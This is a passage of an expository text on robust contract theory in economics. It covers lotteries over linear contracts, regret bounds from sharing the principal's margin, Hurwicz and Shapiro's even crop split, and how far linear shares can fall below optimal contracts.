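The principal can get most of the benefit of randomising with a few contracts. Two equally likely shares of about 33 and 55 percent guarantee her 30.6, three well-chosen shares guarantee 32.8, and ten guarantee 36.5. An earlier paper of the same title by Kambhampati, Toikka and Vohra (2024) shows that such lotteries approach the best guarantee as the number of shares grows. The 2025 paper merges it with Peng and Tang's *Optimal Robust Contract Design*, which also extends the analysis to teams.

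### Why every contract in the lottery can be linear

Even if the principal can use only two or three contracts, she loses nothing by making each of them linear. Kambhampati and colleagues prove this with linear-programming duality, which is easiest to follow for a single contract w. Imagine an opponent who chooses the agent's extra action to minimise the principal's profit. The agent must earn at least U₀(w) from this action, where U₀(w) is his best payoff from the known actions under w. The opponent's problem is a linear program, so it has a dual, a maximisation problem with the same value. The dual is to choose numbers λ ≥ 0 and μ that maximise λU₀(w) + μ, subject to

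λw(y) + μ ≤ y − w(y) for every output y.

Rearranging gives w(y) ≤ (y − μ)/(1 + λ), and the right-hand side is the supporting line from Carroll's proof. If the principal replaces w with this line, the same λ and μ still satisfy the constraint, and U₀ is at least as high, so her guarantee does not fall. She can then drop the fixed payment, as Carroll does.

With a lottery, the opponent can add one action for each contract. Under each contract, the agent must prefer the action meant for it to those meant for the others. These conditions link the contracts, so the principal has to replace them with linear ones in the right order. She can replace a contract if every other contract under which the agent would be tempted to take its action is already linear. Such an order exists unless the temptations form a cycle.

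The proof rules out circles by letting the agent slightly prefer another contract's action without switching to it. Suppose contracts A and B are equally likely, and the agent slightly prefers B's action under A and A's action under B. If the opponent swapped the two actions, the average surplus would stay the same, but the agent would get more of it and the principal less, so the original actions could not have been the worst case. A similar swap works for longer circles and unequal probabilities. The result still holds as the allowed preference shrinks to zero. The principal can therefore straighten the contracts one at a time without changing their probabilities.

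### How much randomising adds

The gain from randomising depends on the cost of the known action. The table gives guarantees for one known action with an average output of 100.

| Cost | Best single share | Its guarantee | Highest share in the best lottery | Lottery's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 64 | 27% | 73.1 |
| 25 | 50% | 25 | 62% | 38.2 |
| 64 | 80% | 4 | 89% | 11.3 |
| 81 | 90% | 1 | 95% | 4.7 |

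As the cost approaches the output, the ratio of the lottery's guarantee to that of the best single share grows without limit, because the single share's guarantee is roughly proportional to the square of the surplus, while the lottery's shrinks only a little faster than the surplus itself. The lottery never adds much more than 13 to the guarantee, though, and it adds little when the surplus is small.

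Part of the gain comes from paying the agent less. In Kambhampati's mixture of two shares, worst-case output is the same as under the best single share, and the principal sometimes keeps more of it. The best lottery can also raise output. In the running example, it gives the agent more than half of output about 28 percent of the time, and he then produces at least as much as he would with a half share.

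Randomising can benefit both parties. If the agent can also produce 30 for free, the best single contract pays him nothing and guarantees the principal 30. The best lottery still guarantees her 38.2, and the agent earns something from almost every share she draws. Kambhampati and colleagues give a similar example. Randomising stops helping once the agent can produce 38.2 or more for free, because the principal then does best to pay him nothing.

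### Is the hedge real?

The lottery guarantees 38.2 only if the agent's technology does not depend on which share is drawn. If it did, each share could be paired with the technology that is worst for it, and the same lottery would guarantee only 14.7, less than the 25 from a half share.

Economists have debated hedging by randomisation since 1961, when Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* defended as deliberate and orderly the common preference for betting on an urn with known proportions of red and black balls over one with unknown proportions. Howard Raiffa replied that tossing a coin removes the reason for this preference. Someone who bets on red from the unknown urn after heads and black after tails has an even chance of winning whichever colour is drawn. A lottery over contracts protects the principal in the same way.

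Saito (2014) objects in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty* that this reasoning fixes the ball's colour and then averages over the coin toss. One can instead fix the result of the toss. After heads, the person holds a bet on red with unknown odds, and after tails a bet on black with unknown odds, so the toss has not helped. This view makes more sense if the ball's colour is settled after the toss. Saito adds that Ellsberg's subjects could not choose a colour freely, so they had nothing to randomise over. This second objection does not apply to a principal who writes her own contracts.

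His remaining objection is that people may not abide by the result of the toss. Kambhampati and colleagues show that the principal has no reason to go back on the draw if she expects the worst-case agent described above, since every share in the lottery earns her the same from him. But suppose she draws a 10 percent share and then applies the maxmin criterion again. That share guarantees her nothing, so she will want to replace it with a half share. If she always does this, her guarantee falls back to 25.

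The axioms behind the maxmin criterion do not settle the dispute. Gilboa and Schmeidler's uncertainty-aversion axiom implies a preference for mixtures that average the payoffs of two options for each type, but it does not determine whether a coin toss produces such a mixture. Saito therefore studies how people rank sets of options. Someone who believes a coin toss does produce these averages gains nothing from adding them to the set, because he can produce them himself. Someone who does not believe this values a set only for its best member, so adding an inferior option does not help him. In the running example, a 30 percent share guarantees only 11.7 on its own, so offering it alongside a half share helps only if randomising works.

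Saito's axioms allow both attitudes and anything in between, which he measures with a weight δ between 0 and 1. Under his formula, a lottery is worth to the principal δ times its guarantee when the technology cannot depend on the draw, plus 1 − δ times the average of the contracts' separate guarantees. The lottery that is best for a principal who fully trusts randomising is worth 26.5 to one with δ = 1/2, barely more than the half share.

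However, some randomising is worthwhile at any positive δ. An even mixture of 50 and 49 percent shares gains the principal 0.25 if the hedge works and loses her 0.01 if it does not, so it is worthwhile if δ is above about 4 percent. The closer the two shares are, the lower this threshold is.

In Ke and Zhang's model (*Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, 2020), some uncertainty is resolved before the person moves and the rest afterwards, so randomising may remove only part of the ambiguity. For instance, an agent's skills exist before the draw, but the tools available to him may depend on later events. Laboratory subjects do not seem to share Raiffa's view. *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (2024) reports that further clarifying the decision problem moved their choices towards ambiguity aversion. This is evidence about what people find reasonable, but it does not show whether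 a lottery would protect a principal.

Whether randomising protects the principal depends largely on when she makes the draw. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that a draw just before she presents the contract should not affect who the agent is or what he can do. Their argument is convincing if she has already chosen the agent. If she draws a share, advertises it and waits for applicants, the share may affect who applies, and she loses some or all of the protection. An agent who learns new methods in response to a high share is less of a problem, because if he could have learned them under any share, they were already part of his technology.

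The guarantee is also an average over the lottery, and a principal with one agent draws only once. If she employs many agents, she can give them different shares in the same proportions as the lottery, assigning the shares at random if the agents differ. Her average profit per agent will then be close to the expected value.

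## Which contract keeps regret small when only the range of the agent's costs is known?

In the last section, the principal had to guard against unknown actions. Here she knows every action the agent can take and the probability of each outcome under it, and is unsure only of what each action costs him. She can start with the best contract for one plausible set of costs and also give the agent a small share of the profit that this contract would leave her.

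The example with outcomes worth 0, 1 or 7 shows how the addition works. The best contract there paid 3 for the outcome worth 7, but the principal's profit fell from 3.5 to 2.5 if the costlier effort cost the agent 2.01 instead of 2. If she also gives him 1 percent of what that contract would have left her, he gets 3.04 for the outcome worth 7 and 0.01 for the outcome worth 1. Her profit under the original contract was 3.5 with the costlier effort and 2.5 with the cheaper one, so the 1 percent share gives him 0.01 more for the costlier effort, which just covers the increase in its cost. He makes that effort, and she keeps 3.465.

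Bernasconi and colleagues prove that a repair of this kind works for any list of actions and any set of possible costs, and they calculate how large the share should be.

### Four kinds of contract

In the model, the agent has a finite list of actions, at least one of which is free. A cost vector lists what each action costs him, and the principal knows only that his vector belongs to an uncertainty set. Outcome values and action costs are scaled so that none exceeds 1. The width of the set, d, is the largest difference in any single action's cost between two vectors in the set. If the principal knows every cost exactly except one, which lies between 0.30 and 0.32, d is 0.02.

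The principal can offer the agent a single contract, a lottery over contracts, a menu of contracts or a menu of lotteries. If she offers a menu of lotteries, he picks the one with the highest expected payoff for him, sees which contract she draws from it, and then acts.

The benchmark for her regret is V(c), the most she could earn if she knew the costs c. It is the same in all four cases, because a principal who knew the costs would gain nothing from menus or lotteries. The agent would choose only one entry from any menu, so the principal could offer that entry alone. At least one contract in any lottery earns her as much as the lottery does on average.

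### Sharing the margin

Let p be the list of payments in some contract, and r the list of what the outcomes are worth to the principal. The repaired contract is

p + α(r − p),

where α is between 0 and 1. For each outcome, the agent receives the old payment plus a fraction α of the principal's margin. The repaired contract is also a mixture, with weight 1 − α on p and weight α on the contract that gives the agent all the output, so it never requires a negative payment.

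Suppose an agent with costs c would take action a under p. The real agent has costs c′, and he takes action b under the repaired contract. Write P for the average payment that p makes for an action, and M for the average margin it leaves the principal. The agent with costs c prefers a to b under p, so

P(a) − c(a) ≥ P(b) − c(b).

The real agent prefers b to a under the repaired contract, so

P(b) + αM(b) − c′(b) ≥ P(a) + αM(a) − c′(a).

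When we add the two inequalities, the payments cancel:

α(M(a) − M(b)) ≤ (c′(a) − c(a)) + (c(b) − c′(b)) ≤ 2d.

The real agent may therefore choose a different action, but its margin is lower by at most 2d/α. The principal also gives away a fraction α of the margin, which costs her at most α because no margin exceeds 1. Compared with what p earns from the agent it was written for, she loses at most

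2d/α + α.

A larger share α reduces the principal's loss from the agent choosing less profitable actions but increases the amount paid to the agent. The sum of these two losses is smallest at α = √(2d), where it equals 2√(2d).

To bound regret, we also need to know how much V varies over the set. The principal could take the best contract for c′, repair it and offer it to an agent with costs c, so V(c) is at least V(c′) − 2√(2d). Bernasconi and colleagues add the two gaps and conclude that the best contract for any cost vector in the set, once repaired, has a regret of at most 4√(2d).

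The principal can halve this bound by choosing which costs to start from. If she writes p for the cost vector with the highest V, no other type could have earned her more, so only the first gap remains and her regret is at most 2√(2d).

When d = 0.02, the repair gives the agent 20 percent of the margin. The original bound on regret is then 0.8 and the halved bound is 0.4, both large given that profit cannot exceed 1. The original bound is informative only if d is below 1/32, and the halved bound only if d is below 1/8.

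Both bounds can also be far too pessimistic. In the running example, suppose the action yields 200 or nothing and costs the agent between 24 and 26. Measured in units of 200, d is 0.01, and the halved bound allows a regret of 57. The principal can limit her regret to 2 by offering a bonus of 52, which pays the agent 26 on average. Under the share in the formula, she would pay him about 35.

The formula overpays here because it allows for every action that might tempt the agent, and in this example he can only work or stay idle. When the principal knows exactly which action tempts him, she can usually change the contract at lower cost. In the example with outcomes worth 0, 1 or 7, raising the bonus to 3.03 would have left her 3.475, slightly more than sharing the margin did. But a higher bonus can backfire if a less profitable action earns it more often, whereas sharing the margin always pushes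 the agent towards actions that are better for her.

### The same repair elsewhere

*The Complexity of Contracts* (2020) uses this mixture for an agent who would gain slightly by departing from the action the principal wants. If δ measures this gain, giving the agent a fraction √δ of the margin lowers the principal's profit by at most about 2√δ. The agent then takes either the intended action or one nearly as profitable.

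In *Screening with an Approximate Type Space*, Madarász and Prat (2010) apply the idea to a seller whose model of buyers' tastes is slightly wrong. She computes the best menu for her model, then discounts each product by a fixed fraction of the profit it would bring her.

The buyer's menu from the first section offers 4 units for 16 or 8 units for 24, and the low-cost supplier, whose cost per unit is 2, is indifferent between the two orders. If his cost is 2.01 instead, he prefers the smaller order, and the buyer's profit from him drops from 24 to 16. She can fix this by raising each price by half a percent of her profit on that order. The larger order then pays 0.12 more and the smaller one 0.08 more, which is just enough to make him willing to fill the larger one again.

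Madarász and Prat (2017), in *Sellers with Misspecified Models*, also consider other ways the seller could adjust her prices. They prove that if she keeps the products in the fitted menu and changes only the prices, her losses vanish as the model improves only if the change includes some profit sharing. Using the fitted menu unchanged does not work. They attribute this to buyers who are close to choosing a very different product, since a tiny error about their tastes can cause a large loss. The seller in their paper has a prior over the types in her model, so they measure her loss against the best menu for the true distribution, while Bernasconi and colleagues need no distribution.

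### A task on which regret stays high

Bernasconi and colleagues construct a task to show that no kind of contract can improve much on a regret proportional to √d. Success is worth 1 and failure nothing. When d = 0.02, effort costs the agent either 0 or 0.02 and guarantees success, while without effort he fails with probability 0.2.

If effort is free, the principal can pay nothing and earn 1. If effort costs 0.02, she must pay 0.1 for success to induce it, because effort raises the chance of success by only 0.2. She then earns 0.9, more than the 0.8 she would get by paying nothing. Her regret is therefore 0.1 if she pays nothing and effort costs 0.02, or if she pays 0.1 and effort is free, and zero otherwise.

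| Payment for success | Effort is free | Effort costs 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

No other single contract guarantees the principal lower regret. If she pays less than 0.1, her regret is at least 0.1 when effort is costly, because the agent doesn't work. If she pays 0.1 or more, her regret is at least 0.1 when effort is free, because he would have worked unpaid. Tossing a coin to choose between the two payments in the table reduces her expected regret to 0.05 in both cases.

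A menu of lotteries cannot reduce the principal's largest regret below 0.05. An agent whose effort is free always succeeds, so if he picks the lottery meant for the other type, he collects its payment for success every time. Any lottery meant for him must pay him at least as much, so the principal gains nothing by offering it and can use one lottery for both types. Every payment in that lottery has a regret of at least 0.1 against one type or the other. Her regret averaged over the two types is therefore at least 0.05, and her largest regret is at least as large as this average.

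For other values of d up to 1/2, the idle agent fails with probability √(2d). The lowest regret is then √(2d)/2 for a single contract and √(2d)/4 for a menu of lotteries. On some tasks, therefore, the principal cannot avoid a regret proportional to √d, whatever she offers. Bernasconi and colleagues call it surprising that a single contract can achieve this rate, although randomising still halves her regret on this task.

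### Why the square root appears

Effort that costs the agent very little can be expensive for the principal to obtain. If effort costs δ and raises the chance of success by f, she has to pay δ/f for success. When f is small, slight uncertainty about δ therefore makes the required payment very uncertain, but she also loses little if the agent stays idle. Her regret is highest at intermediate values of f. The table gives the lowest regret a single contract can achieve for various values of f.

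| Rise in the chance of success (f) | Effort costs 0 or 0.02 | Effort costs 0 or 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.050 |
| 0.15 | 0.017 | 0.033 |
| 0.20 | 0.100 | 0.025 |
| 0.30 | 0.067 | 0.017 |
| 0.50 | 0.040 | 0.010 |

When the possible cost falls to a quarter, the highest regret in the column only halves, from 0.1 to 0.05, because it now occurs on a different task. This maximum over tasks scales with the square root of the possible cost, but regret on any one of the last three tasks also falls to a quarter.

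The same is true of every task with a finite list of actions, once d is small enough. Let g be the gap between the margin of the intended action under the fitted contract p and the next lower margin. The agent switches only to actions that lower the margin by at most 2d/α. If α is slightly more than 2d/g, this limit is less than g, so he does not switch to an action with a lower margin. The principal then gives away a share proportional to d, so her loss is also proportional to d. In the example with outcomes worth 0, 1 or 7, g is 1, which is why a 1 percent share could offset an error of 0.01.

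### What better cost data are worth

Two tasks in the table have higher regret when the range of costs is narrower, which can happen because the two columns describe different pairs of costs. With f = 0.1, effort that costs 0.02 is not worth paying for, so the principal pays nothing and has no regret. She faces a dilemma when effort costs 0.005, because it is then worth paying for.

Better data do not have this effect if they only rule out possibilities. Bernasconi and colleagues therefore consider convex uncertainty sets, in which any average of two possible cost vectors is also possible. They let such a set shrink towards one of its points, as a confidence region might when the principal collects more observations. Widening the set again so that d rises by h can increase the lowest regret of a single contract by at most 4√(2h) and cannot reduce it.

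Every cost vector in the wider set is within h of one in the narrower set. The proof uses the repair again: the principal takes the best contract for the narrower set and shares a fraction √(2h) of her margin with the agent. This lowers her payoff by at most 2√(2h). V also differs between the two neighbouring vectors by at most 2√(2h), so her worst-case regret rises by at most 4√(2h) in total.

Bernasconi and colleagues suggest that the principal could use this result to judge whether more data would be worth acquiring. The result gives her an upper bound on the benefit, which can be far above the actual benefit. If d falls from 0.02 to 0.005, the bound is 0.69. On the task with f = 0.2, the actual benefit of that reduction is 0.075 if the only possible costs are the two extremes. Her present regret is also an upper bound, because learning the costs exactly could never earn her more than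 that, and it is often the more useful one.

The difference between the two rates matters if the principal estimates costs by sampling. The error of an estimate typically shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so she would need 16 times as many observations to halve a regret proportional to √d. Once regret on her particular task is proportional to d, she needs only four times as many. The slow rate therefore applies mainly to a principal who wants one guarantee for all tasks, or whose data are still too rough for her to identify which actions might tempt the agent.

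### When a best contract exists

There is always a single contract that minimizes regret among single contracts, and a menu that minimizes it among menus. When the agent is indifferent between actions, he takes the one the principal prefers. So if a sequence of contracts has ever lower regret, the contract it approaches has regret no higher than the limit of those regrets. Payments stay bounded along such a sequence, because a very large payment for any outcome would cost the principal more than the agent could produce.

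No lottery over a finite list of payments, however, attains the lowest regret on the earlier task, which is worth 1 and costs the agent between 0 and 1. For a given lottery, there may also be no type at which regret is highest. If the principal offers 1/4 or 3/4 with equal probability, an agent whose cost is just above 1/4 accepts only the higher payment, and her regret approaches 5/8 as his cost falls towards 1/4. At exactly 1/4, he accepts either payment, and her regret is only 1/4.

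These complications matter little in practice, since a short list of payments already comes close to the lowest regret. They also disappear if the uncertainty set is finite, in which case a best lottery and a best menu of lotteries both exist.

A menu of contracts never needs more entries than the agent has actions, however many cost vectors are possible. If several types choose different contracts but take the same action, those contracts must all give the same expected pay for that action, because otherwise some type would switch to a better-paying one. The principal can therefore keep one of these contracts and delete the rest. These types can still take the action for the same expected pay, and deleting contracts gives no type a new option.

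The argument fails for menus of lotteries, because an agent may take different actions after different draws. But if there are K possible cost vectors, K lotteries are enough, and none needs more contracts than there are actions.

### Lotteries against menus

Either lotteries or menus can help the principal limit her regret when she is unsure of the agent's costs. In the earlier case, where she worried about unknown actions and followed the maxmin criterion, lotteries raised her guarantee but menus did not.

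On the task with f = 0.2, a lottery has a regret of 0.05, while the best menu has a regret of 0.1, the same as the best single contract. To make the costly agent work, a menu must include a payment of at least 0.1 for success, which the agent whose effort is free can also take. If the costly agent doesn't work, the principal loses 0.1 against that agent. With a lottery, the principal can compromise by getting the costly agent to work half the time.

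Bernasconi and colleagues also construct a task on which menus do better. Suppose the principal wants a table, and either a wooden or a steel one is worth 1 to her. The agent may be a woodworker, a metalworker or a novice.

| Action | Result | Cost to woodworker | Cost to metalworker | Cost to novice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful woodwork | Wooden table | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Hasty woodwork | Wooden table 90% of the time | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
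| Careful metalwork | Steel table | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Hasty metalwork | Steel table 90% of the time | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Improvising | Wooden 47.5%, steel 47.5%, nothing 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The costs of the careful methods differ by at most 0.01 between types, so d is 0.01. If the principal knew she was hiring a woodworker, she would pay 0.019 for a wooden table and nothing for a steel one. He would gain just as much from careful woodwork as from improvising, so he would work carefully, and she would keep 0.981. She would also keep 0.981 with a metalworker, by paying him 0.019 for a steel table and nothing for a wooden one. She would pay a novice nothing and let him improvise, for a profit of 0.95.

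A menu with both of these contracts keeps regret small. Each specialist picks the contract for his own material and works carefully, so the principal has no regret. A novice improvises under either contract, as he would have done unpaid, so the menu's regret is the 0.009 he earns on average.

A single contract cannot motivate both specialists at a reasonable price. If it pays the same for either table, an agent who improvises gets paid 95 percent of the time, so careful work raises his chance of payment by only 5 percentage points. To motivate him, the payment would have to be 0.2. The principal does better to pay nothing and let specialists improvise, which gives a regret of 0.031. She can reduce this to 0.02, the lowest regret of any lottery, by tossing a coin between the two contracts on the menu, but then each specialist faces the wrong contract half the time. If she can rule out novices,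 the menu has no regret, while the best lottery's regret is still 0.02.

In both examples, the advantage of the better method shrinks only in proportion to √d as d falls. Offering a menu of contracts helps when different types do their best work under different contracts, and randomising over contracts helps when one type would always take the contract meant for another.

### Compared with a share of output

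A fitted contract with a small share added has the same form as the mixtures in Antic and Georgiadis, where the principal uses the maxmin criterion and starts from contracts she has already tried.

A linear contract is the special case in which the fitted contract pays nothing. Bernasconi and colleagues note that linear contracts alone cannot achieve the regret bound. The difference appears when there are more outcomes than in their hard task, for example outcomes worth 0, 1 or 7. If costs are known, d is zero and the best contract has no regret, but the principal still earns 0.5 less with the best linear contract. More cost data would not reduce that gap. Their hard task does not show the difference because success is the only valuable outcome there, so any payment for it is a share of output.

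The loss from using a share can be much larger. Suppose an agent can produce exactly 0.368 for free, or any larger amount q up to 1 at a cost of q − (2 + ln q)/e. He is a rescaled version of the agent in the last section who limited every lottery to the same profit, and every share up to 63 percent earns the principal 0.368. But his output is certain and producing 1 costs him only 0.264, so the principal can pay him 0.264 for an output of 1 and nothing for less. She then keeps 0.736, twice as much as with any of those shares.

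That contract is fragile. If producing 1 really costs him 0.274, he produces 0.368 for free and her profit is halved. Adding a 3 percent share of her margin to the contract is enough to prevent this and leaves her 0.714, so she still gets nearly all the benefit of the fitted contract. The share is needed only to keep small errors from causing large losses.

The fitted contract loses its advantage when the errors in the costs are large. In the example with outcomes worth 0, 1 or 7, suppose the cost of each effort may be wrong by up to x in either direction. The difference between the two costs can then be wrong by 2x. To repair the fitted contract, the principal has to share a fraction 2x of her margin, which leaves her earning 3.5(1 − 2x) from every type. The best share of output guarantees the cheaper effort and earns her 3 − x. The repaired contract is better when x is below 1/12. It earns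 3.15 at x = 0.05, compared with 2.95 for the share of output, but 2.8 at x = 0.1, compared with 2.9.

The comparison also depends on what else the principal knows, because the fitted contract relies on her knowing all the actions and probabilities. If she knows only the average output of each effort, the best share is safer than the bonus of 3, even if she adds 1 percent of her margin to the bonus.

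## What fraction of the attainable profit can one contract secure against every type?

Sharing a little of the margin protects a principal who already knows the agent's costs fairly well. But if one possible agent is a thousand times as productive as another, no small correction to a fitted contract will suit both. The principal can still use the ratio criterion and try to secure a fixed fraction of the profit attainable from each type.

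Hurwicz and Shapiro (1978), in *Incentive Structures Maximizing Residual Gain under Incomplete Information*, studied this problem 37 years before Carroll's theorem. A landlord announces how much of the crop a worker may keep, without knowing how productive the worker is or how much he dislikes effort. In a broad class of cases, the landlord does best to split the crop evenly. They also apply the model to a government that taxes workers to pay for national defence.

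### The even split

Suppose that producing y units costs the worker y²/(2θ), where θ can be any positive number, and that output depends only on effort. If the worker keeps a share α of the output, he gains αy − y²/(2θ). He maximizes this by producing y = αθ, which leaves the landlord with α(1 − α)θ.

The largest possible surplus is θ/2, at an output of θ. A landlord who knew θ could collect all of it by paying θ/2 for an output of θ and nothing for less. The share therefore secures the fraction

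α(1 − α)θ / (θ/2) = 2α(1 − α).

This fraction does not depend on θ. It is highest at α = 1/2, where it equals 1/2. If θ is 100, for example, the worker produces 50 and the landlord gets 25 of the possible surplus of 50. The worker gets 12.5 after costs, and the remaining 12.5 is lost because he produces too little.

A half share is the best share for every θ, so a landlord who could only offer shares would gain nothing by learning θ. If he could also offer bonuses, learning θ would let him double his profit.

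The maxmin and regret criteria don't help this landlord choose a contract. Every contract guarantees him zero profit because θ may be close to zero, and every contract has unlimited regret because θ has no upper limit. In a 1977 version of the paper, Hurwicz and Shapiro present their ratio as a form of Savage's regret that uses division instead of subtraction. They chose division because the quantities in their model are related by multiplication.

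### Why no other contract secures half

Hurwicz and Shapiro prove that the even split is the only contract that secures half of the surplus against every agent type θ. They allow contracts with jumps and kinks, as long as the payment is never negative and never exceeds the output.

The proof is simplest for a smooth contract w under which every output is the best choice for some worker. A worker stops where the pay for one more unit equals its cost, so w′(y) = y/θ. The landlord keeps y − w(y), which as a fraction of θ/2 is

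2w′(y)(1 − w(y)/y).

The fraction of the attainable profit that the landlord gets is twice the worker's marginal share (his share of the last unit) times the landlord's share of the whole output. If the worker's marginal and average shares are equal, this fraction is at most 1/2. The landlord can exceed 1/2 at some output only by making the worker's marginal share higher than his average share.

The landlord cannot do this at every output. Suppose he pays half of the first 100 units and 60 percent of any further units. A worker who produces 150 receives 80, and the landlord secures 56 percent of the surplus. But as output grows, the worker's average share also approaches 60 percent, and the landlord's fraction of the surplus falls towards 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48.

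Any contract that secures at least half must have a marginal share no lower than the average share at every output, so the average share never falls as output rises. Near zero output the two shares are equal, so both must be 1/2. The average share cannot exceed 1, so it levels off, and the marginal share comes arbitrarily close to it at some very high outputs. The landlord secures half at those outputs only if the average share levels off at 1/2. Since the average share starts at 1/2, never falls, and levels off at 1/2, it is 1/2 at every output.

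A contract with jumps may leave ranges of output that no worker chooses. Hurwicz and Shapiro replace the contract over each such range with a smooth curve that leaves every worker's choice and pay unchanged. The same argument then applies.

### Which costs the even split survives

The even split remains the only best contract when the landlord also considers other cost functions, provided that marginal cost starts at zero, always rises, and never rises more slowly as output grows. Suppose a worker with such costs produces the same amount under a half share as a quadratic-cost worker, so the landlord earns the same from both. Beyond that output, his marginal cost rises faster than the quadratic-cost worker's, so further production would add less surplus. Below it, his marginal cost is lower, which adds some surplus, but Hurwicz and Shapiro show that this gain never outweighs the loss. The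 landlord therefore secures at least half of the attainable profit.

The even split can perform very badly when the worker's marginal cost stays flat. Suppose his first 10 units cost him nothing and the next 990 cost him 0.6 each. With a half share, he stops at 10 units and the landlord keeps 5, although the possible surplus is 406.

The landlord can also improve on the even split if he knows more about θ. If he knows that θ is at most 100, he can pay y/2 + y²/400. He then earns as much as with the even split when θ is 100 and more when it is lower. At θ = 50 he earns 13.9 instead of 12.5. Against workers with very low θ, this contract still secures only about half of the attainable profit. If he also knows that θ is at least 80, he can pay 40 for an output of 80 and nothing for less, which secures at least 80 percent.

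If the landlord knows that costs are proportional to y^β, the best share of output to pay is 1/β. This is a third when costs are cubic, which secures 58 percent of the surplus, and two-thirds when the exponent is 1.5, which secures 44 percent. If he knows only that the exponent is at least 2, the even split is again the best contract.

Risk aversion lowers the best share of output to offer the worker. Suppose the worker values pay r at r^γ, with γ between 0 and 1, and has quadratic costs. Among contracts that pay a fixed share of output, the best one pays γ/2. If the landlord does not know γ, Hurwicz and Shapiro report that he should offer a quarter of output. This earns him at least three-quarters of what he would earn from the best share if he knew γ.

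### When the agent can lose money

The worker in this model never produces a negative output, but an investment manager can lose the principal's money. If the manager has no savings, he cannot pay his share of the losses. Suppose an unskilled manager gambles and gains or loses 20 with equal probability each period. If he keeps half of each gain and pays nothing towards losses, he earns 5 per period on average, even though his gambles only break even on average.

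Chassang (2013), in *Calibrated Incentive Contracts, Supplementary Material*, extends a solution for long relationships. The principal begins with a benchmark contract that would require the manager to make payments, such as an even split of both gains and losses. She then adjusts his pay over time, never making it negative, so that its total stays close to what the benchmark would have paid.

In a simple version of this idea, she carries losses forward and pays the manager half of any gain that takes his cumulative result above its previous peak. Over 100 periods, the gambler earns about 75 on average instead of 500. His expected pay grows only with the square root of the number of periods, so his expected pay per period shrinks towards zero.

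When losses carry forward, a skilled manager who has been unlucky may be so far below his peak that he stops trying. Chassang's contract therefore also adjusts how much of the principal's money the manager handles in response to his results. Over a long relationship, the principal's average profit approaches what the benchmark would have earned her. If a half share of gains and losses would have secured half of the surplus, the calibrated contract also secures half in the limit. The supplement covers managers and principals who discount future payoffs, other benchmarks, and agents who are not fully rational.

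### How far a share can fall below the best contract

With quadratic costs, a half share earns half as much as the best contract for a known type. For other technologies, every share may earn a far smaller fraction of the best contract's profit. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* constructs a case where the principal knows everything about the agent, each action produces its output with certainty, and all the useful shares earn her the same profit. The table shows a version with four actions.

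| Output | Cost | Surplus | Lowest share that induces it | Principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0% | 1 |
| 10 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 90% | 1 |
| 100 | 97.2 | 2.8 | 99% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 996.3 | 3.7 | 99.9% | 1 |

Each step multiplies output by 10, but the agent must receive such a larger share of output that the principal still keeps only 1. Since output reveals the action, she could instead pay 996.3 for an output of 1,000 and nothing for any lower output, and keep 3.7. If each step multiplied output by a larger number, the best contract would earn her almost 4. With n actions, the best contract can earn her almost n times as much as the best contract that pays the agent a share of output.

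The gap is at most n. As the agent's share rises from zero to one, he moves through the actions in order of increasing surplus. When he is indifferent between two actions, switching to the one with the higher surplus leaves his payoff unchanged, so the principal receives the whole increase in surplus. That increase is no larger than her total profit at that share, which is no larger than her profit from the best share. The largest surplus is the sum of at most n such increases, and no contract can earn her more than that surplus, so no contract can earn her more than n times her profit from the best share.

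If the highest expected output is H times the lowest, the ratio of the best contract's profit to the best share's is at most proportional to the logarithm of H. The same bound holds if H is instead the ratio of the highest cost to the lowest. Dütting and colleagues conclude that shares do badly only when the agent has many actions and both outputs and costs vary enormously. Even with only three outcomes, though, the profit ratio can be arbitrarily large. Contracts other than shares can also do badly. On some tasks with n actions, the best contract earns almost n − 1 times as much as any contract whose payments never fall as output rises.

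The gap also depends on the agent choosing exactly the action that pays him most after costs. In the table, a share of 99.7 percent leaves him 2.5 after costs if he produces 100 and 0.7 if he produces 1,000. If he were willing to give up 1.8, he would produce 1,000 and the principal would keep 3. *The Complexity of Contracts* proves that if the agent is willing to take any action whose payoff is close enough to his best, some share secures a fraction of the surplus that depends only on how close the payoff must be.

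### Averaging over a prior

For a principal with a prior, the average fraction of the surplus that a share secures is often much higher when she is unsure of the agent's costs than when she knows them. If the costs in the table are multiplied by a factor drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, a half share earns her about 126 on average, half of the average surplus of 251. If she knew that the factor was 1, no share would earn her more than 27 percent of the surplus.

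Alon and colleagues show that paying the agent a share of output secures the principal at least a quarter of the average surplus if costs per unit of effort can be as low as zero and higher costs are never more likely than lower ones. This holds for any number of actions. The proof uses the fact that an agent who gets half the output behaves as if he kept all of it but his costs had doubled. An agent with a cost of 1 therefore produces as much as would be efficient for an agent with a cost of 2.

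The principal can match each possible cost with one half as large. The smaller costs cover a range half as wide, but they are at least as likely per unit of range. So if the agent receives half the output, average output is at least half of what it would be if every type acted efficiently. The principal keeps the other half, which is at least a quarter of the efficient output and therefore at least a quarter of the surplus.

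If the lowest possible cost is above zero, Alon and colleagues also require that types with costs close to it not account for too much of the surplus. For instance, if higher costs are still never more likely than lower ones, and types with up to three times the lowest cost account for at most a third of the surplus, some share secures at least a ninth of the surplus.

A half share is even the best possible contract when costs are spread evenly from zero up to a level at which the agent is not worth hiring. An agent's effort then costs the principal twice as much as it costs him, because she must also leave an information rent to types with lower costs. Under a half share he acts as if his own cost had doubled, so he chooses the effort that is best for her.

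The same calculation shows that the landlord in Hurwicz and Shapiro's model can't secure more than half the surplus against every type, even with a menu or lottery. Suppose 1/θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.001 and 1. Even if he knows this, no menu or lottery earns him more than 55 percent of the average surplus, and the limit falls towards 50 percent as the range widens. If he could secure a larger fraction against every type, he would also earn at least that fraction on average.

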